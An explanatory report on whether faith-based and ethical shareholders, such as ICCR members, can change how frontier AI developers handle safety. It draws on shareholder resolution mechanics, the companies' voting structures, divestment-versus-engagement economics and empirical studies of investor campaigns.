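# Can Religious and Ethical Investors Change How Frontier AI Companies Handle Safety?

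## The investors, their tools and the companies they want to influence

Values-driven investors consider religious or ethical commitments as well as financial returns when deciding what to own and how to vote their shares. They include orders of nuns, church pension boards and secular ethical funds. Some have used their shares to press large companies on moral grounds since 1971, beginning with a campaign over business in apartheid South Africa. Lately they have turned to AI. In 2026 two frontier developers, meaning companies that train AI models at or near the highest current level of capability, sold shares to the public for the first time: SpaceX in June and Anthropic in November. Values-driven investors can now buy shares in both. Whether that gives them any say over how either company handles a dangerous model depends a good deal on who already holds the votes.

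### Who the investors are

Religious orders invest mainly to pay for their charitable work and the care of their aging members. Dozens of Catholic congregations do this, including the Adrian Dominican Sisters, and many work through regional coalitions. Denominational pension funds tend to be bigger. Wespath Benefits and Investments manages retirement money for United Methodist clergy in the US, and the Church of England Pensions Board does the same for Anglican clergy in England. Ethical funds such as Trillium Asset Management and Domini Impact Investments sell a similar approach to the public.

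In the United States, many of them belong to the Interfaith Center on Corporate Responsibility (ICCR), a coalition that coordinates its members' dealings with companies. ICCR's annual report, *Shareholder Action for a Better Future* (2026), also lists as members Quaker, Jewish and Muslim investors, several labor unions, and an outer tier of "affiliates" that includes very large ordinary asset managers such as Legal & General Investment Management.

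In *Faith-based Investors and Institutional Shareholders push back on ESG*, Norton interviewed ICCR's chief executive, Josh Zinner. (ESG stands for environmental, social and governance.) Zinner said ICCR had over 300 member institutions, more than half of them faith-based, and described a legal difference between those members and the secular ones. Everyone who manages money for others is a fiduciary, bound to act in their interest. A church fund's mandate includes the church's teachings, so its managers can object to a company's behavior simply because it is wrong, but a secular pension manager has to explain why the behavior will cost the pensioners money.

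That explanation is easier for a universal owner, an investor so widely diversified that harm done by one company lowers the value of its other holdings. If an AI company profits greatly but causes a disaster that damages the rest of the economy, a universal owner may well lose money overall. A religious order and a pension fund can therefore ask a developer for the same thing for different reasons.

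It is hard to determine how much money ICCR's members manage. The annual report gives a figure of over $9 trillion, but that covers the Investor Alliance for Human Rights, an ICCR initiative with more than 150 investors in 14 countries. The average is roughly $60 billion per investor, more than any convent has, so large asset managers must account for most of the total. Presumably most of their clients never asked for a moral investment policy.

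A better guide is how much money is managed by the investors who back a specific demand. When ICCR published guidance on excessive executive pay in April 2026, the investors who backed the accompanying statement together managed $120 billion. For comparison, Anthropic (2026) announced that buyers took 1.127 billion shares at $83 each in its initial public offering (IPO, a company's first sale of shares to the public). That is about $93.5 billion for part of one company. ICCR itself has a small budget. It took in $3.9 million in 2025 and spent slightly more. Its contributors that year included ConocoPhillips, Pfizer and JPMorgan Chase, the kind of companies its members press.

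These investors care about AI, but mostly not about the risks that worry AI safety researchers. Zinner's letter in the annual report says ICCR has "sharpened" its focus on AI and lists work on human rights checks at developers, surveillance, autonomous weapons, data centers, AI in health care, and the effect of digital technology on low-wage workers. The list does not include testing models for dangerous capabilities. Zinner came somewhat closer to safety researchers' concerns when he talked to Norton, naming cybersecurity and how companies govern their use of AI. Elsewhere, the annual report names Anthropic as one of the big spenders on federal lobbying in early 2026.

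### What they can do with a share

The tools range from polite to hostile, but how confrontational a tool is may be a poor guide to how well it works.

A letter is the mildest tool these investors have. It costs almost nothing, and companies can ignore it, but it often leads to talks. Over the past year, 24 investors in ICCR's network used scorecards from Ranking Digital Rights, which grades technology companies on privacy and free expression, to approach ten of these companies, and held talks with nine.

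In those private talks, known as engagement, an investor asks a company to change. In one three-year project, 21 investors held 24 such dialogues with technology and renewable energy companies about doing business in war zones and other high-risk areas. ICCR credits the talks with better risk checks and fuller disclosure, but it is assessing its own work, and outsiders will often struggle to verify its claims. Zinner told Norton that ICCR tracks companies' promises in an internal database, that it cannot announce many of them, and that companies have become less willing to make them in public.

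When talks stall, members file a shareholder resolution, a proposal that goes to a vote at the company's annual meeting. Zinner describes resolutions as a way to get companies to resume talks, and filers often prefer a withdrawal agreement to a vote. In such an agreement, the investor drops the resolution in return for a commitment from the company. For the 2026 season, ICCR's members filed 34 resolutions on lobbying and political spending, and they report eleven agreements on those subjects. If all eleven resulted from those filings, that is about one in three, a respectable rate for investors with tiny stakes. The companies agreed to disclose their spending, but nothing in the report indicates that they agreed to reduce it.

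Shareholders at most large US companies elect the board every year, usually with no rival candidates. Investors can run a "vote-no" campaign, which urges shareholders to withhold support from particular directors. These campaigns rarely remove anyone, but a poor result embarrasses the director. Many companies also require a director who fails to win a majority to offer a resignation, which the rest of the board can refuse. Zinner said investors will turn to vote-no campaigns and lawsuits if they lose the right to file resolutions.

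ICCR's members have already begun to use lawsuits. One, described below, forced a company to deal with a resolution it wanted to drop. In another, ICCR joined a challenge to a Texas law that restricts advice to shareholders on social and environmental votes. Both suits concern shareholders' right to make requests of companies. A suit over how a company actually treats the public would be much harder for a small shareholder to win.

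Divestment means selling a company's shares, or refusing to buy them, on moral grounds. It comes last because an investor who has sold can no longer file proposals, vote or sue as a shareholder.

### From filing to vote

The Nathan Cummings Foundation, a charitable foundation and ICCR member, filed a resolution for the 2026 season asking Axon, which makes Tasers and police body cameras, to disclose its political spending. A filer sends the company a short text with a request and the reasons for it some months before the annual meeting. US federal Rule 14a-8 requires listed companies to print qualifying resolutions on the ballot they send to shareholders, so the filer doesn't have to pay to contact every shareholder itself.

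The company can then bargain, print the text, or look for grounds to leave it out. Axon planned to leave it out. A company would normally have asked the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US market regulator, for its view, but the SEC had suspended that process in November 2025. ICCR counts eight companies that tried to drop political spending resolutions the following season. The foundation sued Axon, and in the settlement Axon agreed to publish detailed annual figures on its direct political spending.

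If the filer and the company don't reach a settlement, the resolution goes on the ballot, with a statement from the board explaining why shareholders should reject it. Proxy advisers, firms that advise big funds on how to vote, publish their recommendations. Most funds vote electronically before the meeting, so the result is usually decided by the time the filer gets a few minutes to speak there. The company reports the count within days. Resolutions on political spending do unusually well. In 2025 they averaged 41.4% of the vote, and five won majorities.

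Even a majority vote for a shareholder resolution is usually not binding. Under the corporate law of Delaware and most other states, directors run the company, and shareholders cannot order them to adopt a particular business policy. Filers therefore word their resolutions as requests, partly because a company could refuse to print a resolution worded as an order. Shareholders can make some binding changes, for instance to a company's bylaws, but these mostly concern procedure. A board that ignores a majority still takes a risk, since proxy advisers and large funds may oppose its members at the next election. A resolution's influence therefore comes mostly from this threat to directors' seats, which has no force at a company where one person can reelect the whole board.

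### What would count as a change in safety

The Axon settlement is easy to score: either the figures appear each year or they don't. AI safety is harder, because a developer can say a great deal about it while doing very little. The useful thing to watch is safety conduct, meaning what a developer observably does about severe risks, such as a model that helps someone build a biological weapon or one that slips out of its operators' control. Five kinds of act leave traces that an outsider can check:

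- Testing before release. The developer publishes what it tested for, what it found, and dates that show the tests came before the launch.
- Outside evaluation. A named organization gets access to the model and can publish its findings. The terms matter a lot, since a developer may give an evaluator three days or three months, and may or may not keep a veto over the report.
- Security, above all protection of the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) against theft. Outsiders see little of this, and an independent audit is probably the best evidence they can hope for.
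- Incident reports. Anyone can compare the date of the incident with the date on which the company disclosed it.
- Delays. Holding back a release or a training run costs real money, so it is harder to fake than the rest, although a company might describe an ordinary engineering delay as a safety decision.

A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. A developer that publishes one has promised to follow it, but has not yet shown that it will. This matters for investors because they usually win reports or new policies. These can lead to changes in conduct, and they give critics something to hold the company to, but they should not count as changes in conduct by themselves, and neither should private assurances to shareholders. This standard is a little unfair to ICCR, which says some of its successes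 are confidential, but successes that nobody can see can't be used as evidence.

### The companies

Seven companies matter most here. Microsoft and Amazon train their own models and have also supplied money and computing power to OpenAI and Anthropic. SpaceX is included because it absorbed xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, in February 2026.

| Company | Listed or private (December 2026) | Legal form | Who holds voting control |
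| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Alphabet (owner of Google) | Listed | Ordinary corporation with dual-class shares | Founders Larry Page and Sergey Brin, with just over half the votes |
| Meta | Listed | Ordinary corporation with dual-class shares | Mark Zuckerberg, with about 60% of the votes |
| Microsoft | Listed | Ordinary corporation, one vote per share | No one; fund managers are the largest holders |
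| Amazon | Listed | Ordinary corporation, one vote per share | No one; founder Jeff Bezos has less than a tenth of the votes |
| Anthropic | Listed since November 2026 | Public benefit corporation with several share classes | A trust elects most of the board; the co-founders have 50.1% of the votes on most other matters |
| OpenAI | Private | Public benefit corporation, formerly a capped-profit company | The nonprofit OpenAI Foundation, which appoints the board |
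| SpaceX (with xAI) | Listed since June 2026 | Ordinary corporation with dual-class shares | Elon Musk, with over 80% of the votes |

In a dual-class share structure, some shares carry more votes than others, usually to keep founders in control. SpaceX's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed before going public, describes a typical version in which the public buys Class A shares with one vote each, while Class B shares, nearly all of them Musk's, carry ten. SpaceX's *Prospectus for the public offering to retail investors* (2026) put Musk's share of the votes after the offering at about 83.6%. Fortune (2026) reported 82.4% from a US filing made at about the same time, but either figure gives him a large majority.

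A public benefit corporation is a for-profit company whose directors must balance profit, the interests of people the company affects, and a stated public purpose. Anthropic's purpose, according to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly "for the long-term benefit of humanity." In principle, this helps values-driven investors, who can ask the directors to do what the charter already obliges them to consider, but it doesn't give those investors any more votes.

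OpenAI invented the capped-profit company, in which investors could earn only up to a fixed multiple of what they put in and a nonprofit held control. It dropped the cap when it became a public benefit corporation in October 2025, but the nonprofit stayed in charge. CBS News' *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO* (2026) covered the company's first formal step toward a listing. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026), published on December 1, reports that OpenAI has delayed the listing and now expects to go public in the first half of 2027, and that it has cut its fundraising target to $20 billion after investors showed less interest than it had hoped. Until OpenAI lists, nobody can use Rule 14a-8 to put a resolution to its owners.

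At companies that founders control, the official result of a vote shows little of what other shareholders think. A better measure is outside support, the share of votes in favor after excluding those of controlling insiders. Suppose a resolution at SpaceX won 41.4% of ordinary shareholders' votes, the same support that political spending resolutions received across the market in 2025. With Musk's 83.6% of the votes against it, the official result would be 6.8%. If every shareholder except Musk voted for it, the result would be 16.4%. At Anthropic, the maximum is 49.9%.

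Of the seven companies, only Microsoft and Amazon have no controlling shareholder, so they are the only ones where outside shareholders could win a vote that management opposed. Their own models have also, arguably, mattered least at the frontier.

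## What economic theory predicts about selling shares and about voting them

Economists divide an unhappy shareholder's options into exit, meaning divestment, and voice, meaning votes and engagement. Campaigners often prefer exit because it seems to deprive the company of money. The main economic models favor voice, at least for publicly listed companies, but under conditions that frontier developers often fail to meet.

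### Why selling does so little

Selling a share on the stock market takes no money from the company, because the buyer pays the seller. Divestment can hurt the company only through its share price. *The Effect of Green Investment on Corporate Behavior* (Heinkel, Kraus and Zechner, 2001) models how this happens. When ethical investors refuse to hold a polluter's shares, other investors must hold more of them and bear more of the company's risk, which they will do only at a lower price. The lower price raises the company's cost of capital, the return it must offer to attract money. If this penalty exceeds the cost of cleaning up, the company cleans up.

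Heinkel and colleagues found, using numbers they considered realistic, that ethical investors would need to control more than 20% of invested money before any polluter reformed. They estimated that ethical investors actually controlled 10% or less.

Berk and van Binsbergen (2025), in *The Impact of Impact Investing*, boiled the penalty down to a formula short enough to work by hand. The extra yearly return that shunned companies must offer, compared with a world where nobody shuns them, is approximately:

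MRP × V_D × γ/(1 − γ) × (1 − ρ²)

- MRP is the market risk premium, the extra yearly return that investors expect from shares over a safe asset. Berk and van Binsbergen use 6%.
- V_D is the shunned companies' share of the whole stock market by value. They use 27%.
- γ is the fraction of wealth that ethical investors hold. Dividing it by 1 − γ shows how heavily their refusal weighs on everyone else.
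- ρ is the correlation between returns on the shunned shares and returns on the rest. They measured 0.93, where 1 would mean that the two groups always move together.

In Berk and van Binsbergen's main case, ethical investors hold 2% of wealth, and the penalty is 6% × 27% × (0.02/0.98) × (1 − 0.93²), which they give as 0.44 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point). If ethical investors held 20%, the third term would be 0.20/0.80, or 0.25, and the penalty would rise to about 5.5 basis points. On roughly $93.5 billion, the size of Anthropic's public offering, the penalty would be about $4 million a year in the first case and $51 million in the second. Holding back a major model for a month would presumably cost a leading developer far more than either.

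The effect is small largely because shunned and acceptable shares rise and fall together, so an ordinary investor can swap one for the other without much extra risk and asks for very little in return. Berk and van Binsbergen also tried a correlation of 0.8 with a smaller group of shunned companies, and still found an effect of only 0.79 basis points. They think ethical investors would need over 80% of the market to have a significant effect. The older model's threshold of 20% is much lower, but Heinkel and colleagues were measuring what it would take for the first polluter to reform.

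A boycott of a single developer would be even weaker. V_D would shrink, and *Exit versus Voice* (Broccardo, Hart and Zingales, 2022) points out that other investors would buy the target's shares from the boycotters and sell them shares in other companies. In the paper's model, this trade has no effect on prices.

Refusing to buy a frontier developer's new shares starts to matter when willing buyers are scarce. The developer receives the cash from those shares and needs vast amounts of it for chips and data centers, so it might seem easier to pressure than an oil company. But if investors want more shares than are on offer, another buyer takes whatever a church fund turns down, and the developer gets the same cash. Berk and van Binsbergen expect this for any project that looks profitable. OpenAI, however, has already cut its fundraising target after a disappointing response from investors,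 and a very large pension fund that refused to buy at such a moment might force it to accept a worse price.

Leaving an AI developer short of money would not necessarily make anyone safer. *Counterproductive sustainable investing* reports that dirty companies pollute more when they are short of money, and a developer in that position might well cut spending on testing before spending on chips.

Two better arguments for exit concern publicity and workers. Broccardo and colleagues concede that their model leaves out how campaigns change minds, and they think exit does this better than voice, because each famous institution that sells is a fresh news story while a shareholder vote makes the news at most twice. They also suggest that a boycott by workers could be more effective than one by customers where skilled people are hard to replace. AI researchers surely are hard to replace, so a divestment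 campaign that embarrassed a developer's staff might achieve more than its effect on the share price would suggest.

The other argument for selling is conscience. In 1758 the Quakers' yearly meeting in Philadelphia told its members to stop holding slaves, and it didn't first estimate the effect on slave prices. A religious order may likewise sell a developer's shares because it thinks owning them is wrong. That decision doesn't depend on the formula, but the order shouldn't expect the sale to change the developer.

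### Why a vote can do more

Broccardo and colleagues model a company that does harm h to the public and could avoid it by spending d. Society gains from the spending whenever h is greater than d. They assume that some shareholders care a little about strangers, with a weight λ between 0 and 1. A shareholder with a λ of 0.01 would give up $1 to bring other people $100 of benefit.

A shareholder who owns a fraction s of the company pays s × d if it cleans up. The rest of the world gains h, minus the cost that falls on the other shareholders. So the shareholder votes for the change if:

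λ × [h − (1 − s) × d] > s × d

As s shrinks toward zero, the right-hand side does too, and the condition becomes h > d for anyone whose λ is above zero. Small shareholders therefore vote the way a benevolent planner would want, because voting that way costs them almost no money.

For example, in 1984 the chemical company DuPont could have burned a toxic chemical for $19 million, but released it into the Ohio River, where it did an estimated $350 million of damage. The Bronfman family owned about 20% of DuPont, so burning the chemical would have cost them $3.8 million, and they would have wanted it only if their λ was above about 0.01. (Broccardo and colleagues stress that they have no evidence the family took part in the decision.) Burning it would have cost an investor with $500,000 spread across the whole US stock market 19 cents. With the same figures, nobody in the model divests unless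 some investors have a much higher λ, of at least 0.04.

The result requires a majority to care at least slightly, so a moral minority can't win a vote alone. It can get the question onto the ballot, which takes money and effort that most people won't spend. If putting the DuPont question to a vote had cost $1 million, only investors with a λ above about 0.003 would have paid into a fund to do it, but everyone else with a λ above zero would then have voted yes. ICCR's members try to work in roughly this way. Investors with 5% of the votes need a little over 47% of the remaining votes to win.

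For that to happen, several other things have to be true:

- No opponent can hold most of the votes. In an earlier summary of their work, Broccardo and colleagues named Mark Zuckerberg's control of Facebook as a case where engagement is infeasible, along with companies that aren't listed.
- The minority must keep its shares. Whoever buys them will probably care less.
- Fund managers, who cast most of the votes, must vote as their clients would wish. Funds can ask their clients, let them vote directly, or advertise a voting policy and see who invests.
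- The vote must bind the company, and most US shareholder resolutions don't.
- Shareholders must know roughly how large h and d are.

The last condition is the hardest to meet with AI. Broccardo and colleagues assume that everyone knows the harm, which is reasonable for a chemical in a river. Nobody can measure the expected harm from releasing a frontier model, and the company knows more about it than its shareholders do. Two equally kind investors could vote on opposite sides because one thinks the chance of catastrophe is one in ten, which would justify almost any precaution, and the other thinks it is one in ten million, which would not justify many of them. So an investor who wants to win votes on AI safety probably has to spend more effort persuading other shareholders that the danger is real than appealing to their consciences.

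The same logic casts some doubt on the idea that founders oppose precautions because they have so much money at stake. For a catastrophe that could kill millions, h is so large that even a founder with a big holding and a small λ should want precautions. A founder who resists them may instead believe that the risk is low or that a rival would handle it worse.

Investors might not always need votes to change what a company does. Kahn, Matsusaka and Shu (2026) found that companies cut their carbon emissions when environmentally minded public pension funds owned more of them, with no sign of extra resolutions or votes against directors.

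### Paying a company to behave better

An investor can also attach conditions to the money it offers. Oehmke and Opp (2024), in *A Theory of Socially Responsible Investment*, model a company that can produce in a dirty way or in a clean way that costs more. Ordinary investors have plenty of money and will fund either. An ethical fund that cares only about the harm done by companies it owns will buy clean companies, earn normal returns and change nothing, because those companies would have been clean without it.

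To have an effect, an ethical fund has to consider what a company would do without its money and accept a loss. It might overpay for green bonds in exchange for the company's promise to produce cleanly, while ordinary investors buy ordinary bonds at a fair price. Or it might overpay for a special class of shares that controls how the company produces. The fund's money may therefore do the most good at a company that causes a lot of harm, as long as the deal prevents enough of it.

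By this standard, an investor who buys Anthropic's shares at the market price because it seems like the careful developer achieves very little. The investment would have to cause a change that would not otherwise happen. Oehmke and Opp find that an ethical fund is most effective when a company wants to produce cleanly but can't raise enough to do so at full scale, since the fund can then pay for extra clean production. A developer with eager investors doesn't have that problem. If a safer training plan reduced its profit by $1 billion, the fund would have to overpay by about $1 billion, less whatever the founders would willingly give up. One such deal would cost the investors behind ICCR's executive pay statement nearly 1% of the $120 billion they manage, and much of that money has to pay pensions.

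*Socially Responsible Divestment* (Edmans, Levit and Schneemeier, 2022) compares refusing to own anything in an industry with a cheaper kind of reward, in which the investor buys a company's shares only if it behaves well by its industry's standards. A blanket refusal keeps the industry smaller, but it gives managers no reason to improve, since the investor will stay away regardless. Holding shares in a company that improves supports its share price, which managers care about, but it also helps a harmful company raise money and grow.

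In an earlier account of the model, Edmans and colleagues concluded that rewarding companies for improving works better when the improvement costs little and does a lot of good. They suggested fossil fuels as an example, and thought that refusing to invest might suit controversial weapons, which are harder to make less harmful. People who worry about AI disagree over whether frontier AI is more like fossil fuels or controversial weapons. If testing and security can remove most of the danger, investors should hold shares in the developer that does them best. But if nobody yet knows how to make a much more capable model safe, holding shares in the most careful developer mainly helps it build one sooner.

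The strategy also depends on the investor keeping its word. An investor who cares strongly about the harm will be tempted to stay away even after the company reforms, and managers who foresee this won't reform. Edmans and colleagues therefore find that companies reform only when the investor's concern is moderate, which is a problem for religious investors known for firm principles. More disclosure, which the earlier account counted as a help, can also discourage reform, because the share price then reflects the cost of reform more fully. Like divestment, the reward acts through the share price, which small investors barely move.

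### Owners of the whole market

The arguments so far assume that someone cares about strangers. A universal owner doesn't need that motive to oppose harmful conduct, because harm to its other holdings costs it money. Broccardo and colleagues accept this point but set it aside because they want to count harm to people who own no shares.

A universal owner has reason to worry about catastrophic AI risk, because no fund could diversify away from a disaster that wrecked the whole economy. But it also owns the expected gains from AI, both at the developers and at all the companies that hope to use their models.

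In an invented example, a fund has $100 billion, and a developer skips some tests to release a model early. This adds one percentage point to the chance of a catastrophe that would halve the fund's value, an expected loss of $500 million. If the early release makes the whole economy more productive and raises the fund's expected value by 2%, the fund gains $2 billion, which outweighs that loss, so it should favor the early release. If the release instead mostly takes customers from another developer whose shares the fund also owns, losses on those shares offset most of the gain. The fund then gains perhaps $100 million, less than the expected loss, and should want the tests done.

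So a universal owner has good financial reasons to oppose a race between developers for market share, but much weaker ones to oppose fast progress in general. Its financial calculations also include only the value of its portfolio, so a catastrophe that killed everyone would count as a 100% loss, no worse than a crash that wiped out the fund but left its pensioners alive. An investor needs a moral reason to treat the catastrophe as vastly worse, and a church fund can give one more easily than a secular pension manager can.

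### The problem of rivals

If one developer slows down, its competitors may not. In the pollution model, a company that stops dumping makes the river cleaner even if a factory upstream keeps dumping. AI risk may depend more on the least careful developer at the frontier. If a cautious company delays a dangerous model and a rival releases a similar one the next month, the public is exposed to the danger only a month later, and the cautious company may have lost customers and staff. Investors might even make things worse if they can restrain only the developers that listen to them.

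Broccardo and colleagues see a related problem when founders first raise money. If investors expect a company to sacrifice profit, they value it at less than it costs to set up, so a founder without personal wealth can't start it. Once the company has paid its setup costs, it earns a surplus and can give up some profit to behave well without going out of business. Frontier developers may never reach that stage, because every new generation of models needs another huge round of spending.

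One reply is to make the same demand of every developer at once. Broccardo and colleagues show that diversified shareholders who would vote to clean up one company should also vote to clean up all of them, because the cost and the benefit grow together, though shareholders may balk if the total cost is large enough to hurt them. Restraint should also cost each developer less when its rivals accept it too. The big fund managers already own shares in Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft, and a filer can send much the same resolution to each company. The filer could also ask for a promise that takes effect only once the other developers have made it.

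This answers part of the objection. Shareholders can't outvote the founders who control several of these companies, they can't vote at OpenAI, and most have no influence over developers in China. Their success therefore depends largely on what they ask for. A developer can lose its lead through a long delay, so it will resist one unless its rivals wait too. Publishing test results or admitting an outside evaluator would set it back much less. Better protection against the theft of a model's weights may even help a developer stay ahead, which gives it a competitive reason to agree.

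## Statistical studies and field experiments on investor pressure

Economic theory suggests that investors will usually influence a company more by making requests and voting their shares than by selling them, and that they should ask for things the company can afford. Researchers have tested this mostly on pollution and climate change, where the data are best. None of the large studies is about AI safety, but they give a rough idea of how often investor pressure works. Estimates depend heavily on how success is defined.

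A company's response to investor pressure could be a promise, such as a target for cutting emissions by 2035; a disclosure about its conduct or risks; or an outcome, such as less poison leaving a factory. At an AI company, a safety framework is mainly a promise, a report of test results is a disclosure, and a postponed release is an outcome. Much of this literature covers promises because they are the easiest for companies to give and for researchers to count.

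Researchers must also work out whether investors caused the outcomes they count. If an ethical fund asks 100 companies for a climate target and 30 set one, the fund may have persuaded all 30 or none of them. As Heeb and Kölbel (2024) point out in *The Impact of Climate Engagement*, fund managers like to report successes, and their access to executives helps them learn what a company already plans to do. A manager could therefore build an excellent record by asking only for changes that companies were about to make anyway.

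### Engagement, as investors record it

Dimson, Karakaş and Li (2015), in *Active Ownership*, studied confidential records of one large investor's engagements with US companies from 1999 to 2009. Karakaş (2015), in a summary with the same title, describes the investor as having a major commitment to responsible investment. An engagement counted as a success if the company did what the investor had asked.

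After successful engagements, the companies' shares did better than would otherwise be expected, but not after unsuccessful ones. Across both kinds, the average gain was 2.3% in the year after the first contact, according to a passage from the paper that Yeoh (2017) quotes in *Active ownership academic study*. The changes companies agreed to may not have caused the gains, because companies were also more likely to agree if they had a reputation to protect and the capacity to make changes. A thriving company can agree more easily than a struggling one, and its shares may rise simply because it is thriving.

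Barko, Cremers and Renneboog (2021) also found that engagement works, but their study has a similar weakness. Heeb and Kölbel raise this problem with the earlier studies as a whole, which relied on fund managers' records of whom they approached, what they wanted and whether they got it.

In *Coordinated Engagements*, Dimson, Karakaş and Li (2026) later studied investors who approach companies as a group. According to a research brief from the Kellogg School of Management (2025), 224 investment organizations targeted 960 listed companies in projects that began between 2007 and 2015, using a platform run by the Principles for Responsible Investment, a UN-supported network. The average engagement involved 26 investors and lasted about two years. Another summary of the study, Altiorem's *Coordinated engagements*, puts the average success rate at 52.7%.

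Groups did well when one investor led and the others supported it. A plausible reason is that in a group of 26 with no leader, each member can leave the work to the others. Investors were more likely to lead if they had a large stake in the company and a formal process for engagement. Religious orders rarely have a large stake, so they may do best to find a pension fund to lead. However, investors may volunteer to lead campaigns they already expect to win. If so, finding a leader wouldn't much help a campaign with little chance of success.

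Climate Action 100+, the largest coalition, has a less impressive record. It presses the world's biggest corporate emitters of greenhouse gases to act on climate change. By 2023 it had more than 700 members, who managed $68 trillion and owned an average of 19.5% of each of these companies. The Economist reported in 2021 that the companies had improved their targets and disclosure more than others had. But companies under that much public scrutiny might have improved anyway.

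*Can Investor Coalitions Drive Corporate Climate Action?* (Hastreiter, 2026) compares the companies an investor coalition targeted with other large emitters in the same industries, before and after the coalition started work in December 2017. The coalition began with the 100 biggest listed emitters, so it couldn't have picked them for being ready to reform. Six months later it added 61 more companies, including Walmart and BMW, without publishing a clear reason for choosing them.

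Companies on the list set more ambitious medium- and long-term targets, but the effect came mainly from the 61 that the coalition had chosen at its own discretion. Hastreiter found no significant effect on short-term targets, disclosure, or carbon intensity (emissions per unit of output). The coalition's effect was also not significantly larger at companies where its members owned a larger share. Distant targets are easy to concede to a persistent investor, because a chief executive who promises a cut for 2040 will probably have retired by then.

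Failing to detect an effect doesn't prove there was none, and the first 100 companies, which include Exxon Mobil and Coal India, may be unusually hard to change. Still, Hastreiter works at a research center that supplies the coalition with data, so the study is unlikely to be biased against the coalition.

### Votes that barely pass

Shareholder votes offer a way around the selection problem, because a proposal needs 50% to pass and some proposals land very close to that line. The method has five steps:

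1. Start from the reason a simple comparison fails. Companies whose shareholders pass a proposal may have worse managers or more activist owners than companies whose shareholders reject one, so the two groups would probably have fared differently with no vote at all.
2. Keep only the close votes, say those between 48% and 52%. A proposal with 50.3% and one with 49.7% had almost the same support, and a single fund changing its mind could have reversed either result.
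3. Check that the companies on each side of the line looked alike before the vote in size, profits and so on. If they did, the vote sorted them almost as a coin toss would have.
4. Compare what happened to them afterward. A sudden jump at 50% is probably an effect of passing.
5. Adjust for the fact that most of these votes don't bind the board. Suppose boards adopt 60% of the proposals that barely pass and 20% of those that barely fail, and that companies on the passing side gain 1% in value. Passing raised the chance of adoption by 40 percentage points, so adoption itself is worth about 1% divided by 0.4, or 2.5%.

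Cuñat, Giné and Guadalupe (2012), in *The Vote Is Cast*, applied this method to corporate governance proposals and found that share prices rose when one narrowly passed. Flammer (2015), in *Does Corporate Social Responsibility Lead to Superior Financial Performance?*, applied it to social and environmental proposals and also found that share prices rose when one narrowly passed, and that the companies' financial results later improved.

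These studies are clever, but they mostly measure financial returns. They show that shareholders gained when such proposals passed, not whether the public did. The sample is also unusual because ethical investors can't get a proposal to 50% by themselves. A close vote therefore means that many ordinary investors supported it too, presumably because they expected it to be profitable. The results provide little evidence about demands that would cost the company money. Boards also lobby hardest when they expect a close vote, so luck may not be the only thing that determines whether a proposal narrowly passes or fails.

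*Shareholder Activism and Firms' Voluntary Disclosure of Climate Change Risks* (Flammer, Toffel and Viswanathan, 2021) found that large US companies disclosed more about their climate risks after shareholders filed environmental resolutions, especially when the filers were institutional investors. A resolution doesn't need a majority to have this effect, so the finding is more useful to small investors than the work on close votes. But filers may choose companies that are close to publishing anyway. A difference in what investors requested might also explain Hastreiter's contrary result on disclosure, since filers usually ask for one particular report and Climate Action 100+ wanted broader changes.

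### New York's pension funds and the polluters

The best evidence that investors can change an outcome comes from a campaign by New York City's public pension funds. In November 2014 the funds launched the Boardroom Accountability Project and filed proposals at many companies for "proxy access," the right of long-term shareholders to nominate directors. They cited climate change, board diversity or excessive executive pay, depending on the company. They chose the climate targets from a list of the world's largest owners of coal, oil and gas reserves.

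Naaraayanan, Sachdeva and Sharma (2026), in *The Real Effects of Environmental Activist Investing*, identified 62 cases in which the funds had environmental concerns. Before the campaign, these companies' plants produced roughly a quarter of all US emissions. The researchers matched each company with one the campaign had not targeted, in the same broad industry and with a similar financial profile and sustainability score. They compared the two from three years before the campaign targeted the company to three years after. Their main data came from the Environmental Protection Agency, which collects figures from individual plants on each toxic chemical they release.

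Toxic releases per dollar of sales fell by about 15% relative to the paired companies' plants. Production held steady, so the fall did not come from lower output. The companies modified equipment, improved operating practices, and began treating more waste on site, and power plants spent more on pollution controls. Air monitors within two miles of the plants recorded a 29.5% fall in fine particles. That is surprisingly large, given how much of this pollution comes from traffic and other sources, but the monitor readings have the advantage that the companies didn't report them themselves.

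All this seems to have cost shareholders money. Profitability fell by 3.3 percentage points, and the paired companies had earlier averaged 5.1%. The targets' share prices also slipped after most investors learned of the proposals. This differs considerably from Flammer's result and is more encouraging for anyone who wants a company to make expensive changes.

Naaraayanan and colleagues think the campaign worked because directors took the threat seriously. Three of the four largest US pension funds, with over $650 billion between them, supported it. These funds seldom sell their shares, so boards could not expect them to leave. Companies eventually adopted nearly 90% of the proposals, and their changes matched the funds' complaints. Those targeted over diversity or executive pay changed in those respects, but their pollution stayed the same.

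The New York funds' results contrast with those of Climate Action 100+, which had far more money behind it. A plausible explanation is that the New York funds asked for power over directors' jobs instead of relying on directors to honor a climate commitment.

The 15% figure warrants some caution. Oil prices collapsed just as the campaign began, and the campaign had picked companies by their fossil fuel reserves. The paired companies came from the same broad industries but presumably owned smaller reserves, so cheap oil might explain part of the difference, particularly in profits. However, the researchers got similar results after leaving out companies that filed for bankruptcy. It is also odd that the main finding concerns toxic chemicals, since the funds complained about climate change. Greenhouse gas emissions fell as well, but the researchers could check this only in a much smaller sample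 weighted toward large plants.

### Ethical funds and divestment

There is much less evidence that funds change companies by simply buying shares in those they approve of. *Does Socially Responsible Investing Change Firm Behavior?* (Heath, Macciocchi and colleagues, 2023) studied mutual funds that describe themselves as socially responsible, of which there were 602 by 2019. All of them claimed to choose companies that behave well, and 81% also claimed to engage with companies to improve their behavior. The funds did choose better-behaved companies. Those in which they owned more shares polluted less, had fewer workers hospitalized, and had more women on their boards.

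To test the claim about improvement, Heath and colleagues needed ethical funds to receive extra money for reasons unrelated to the companies they owned. They used the star ratings that Morningstar, an investment research company, calculates from funds' past returns. Two funds with almost identical returns can fall just above and just below the cutoff for a star. The researchers matched ethical funds with ordinary funds that had nearly the same record but one star fewer. The extra star left the ethical funds with about 23% more money, and the researchers worked out which companies this money would have reached.

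None of the 18 measures tracked at those companies, including pollution, injuries and employee satisfaction, changed significantly within three years. The result was the same whether or not the fund claimed to engage with companies.

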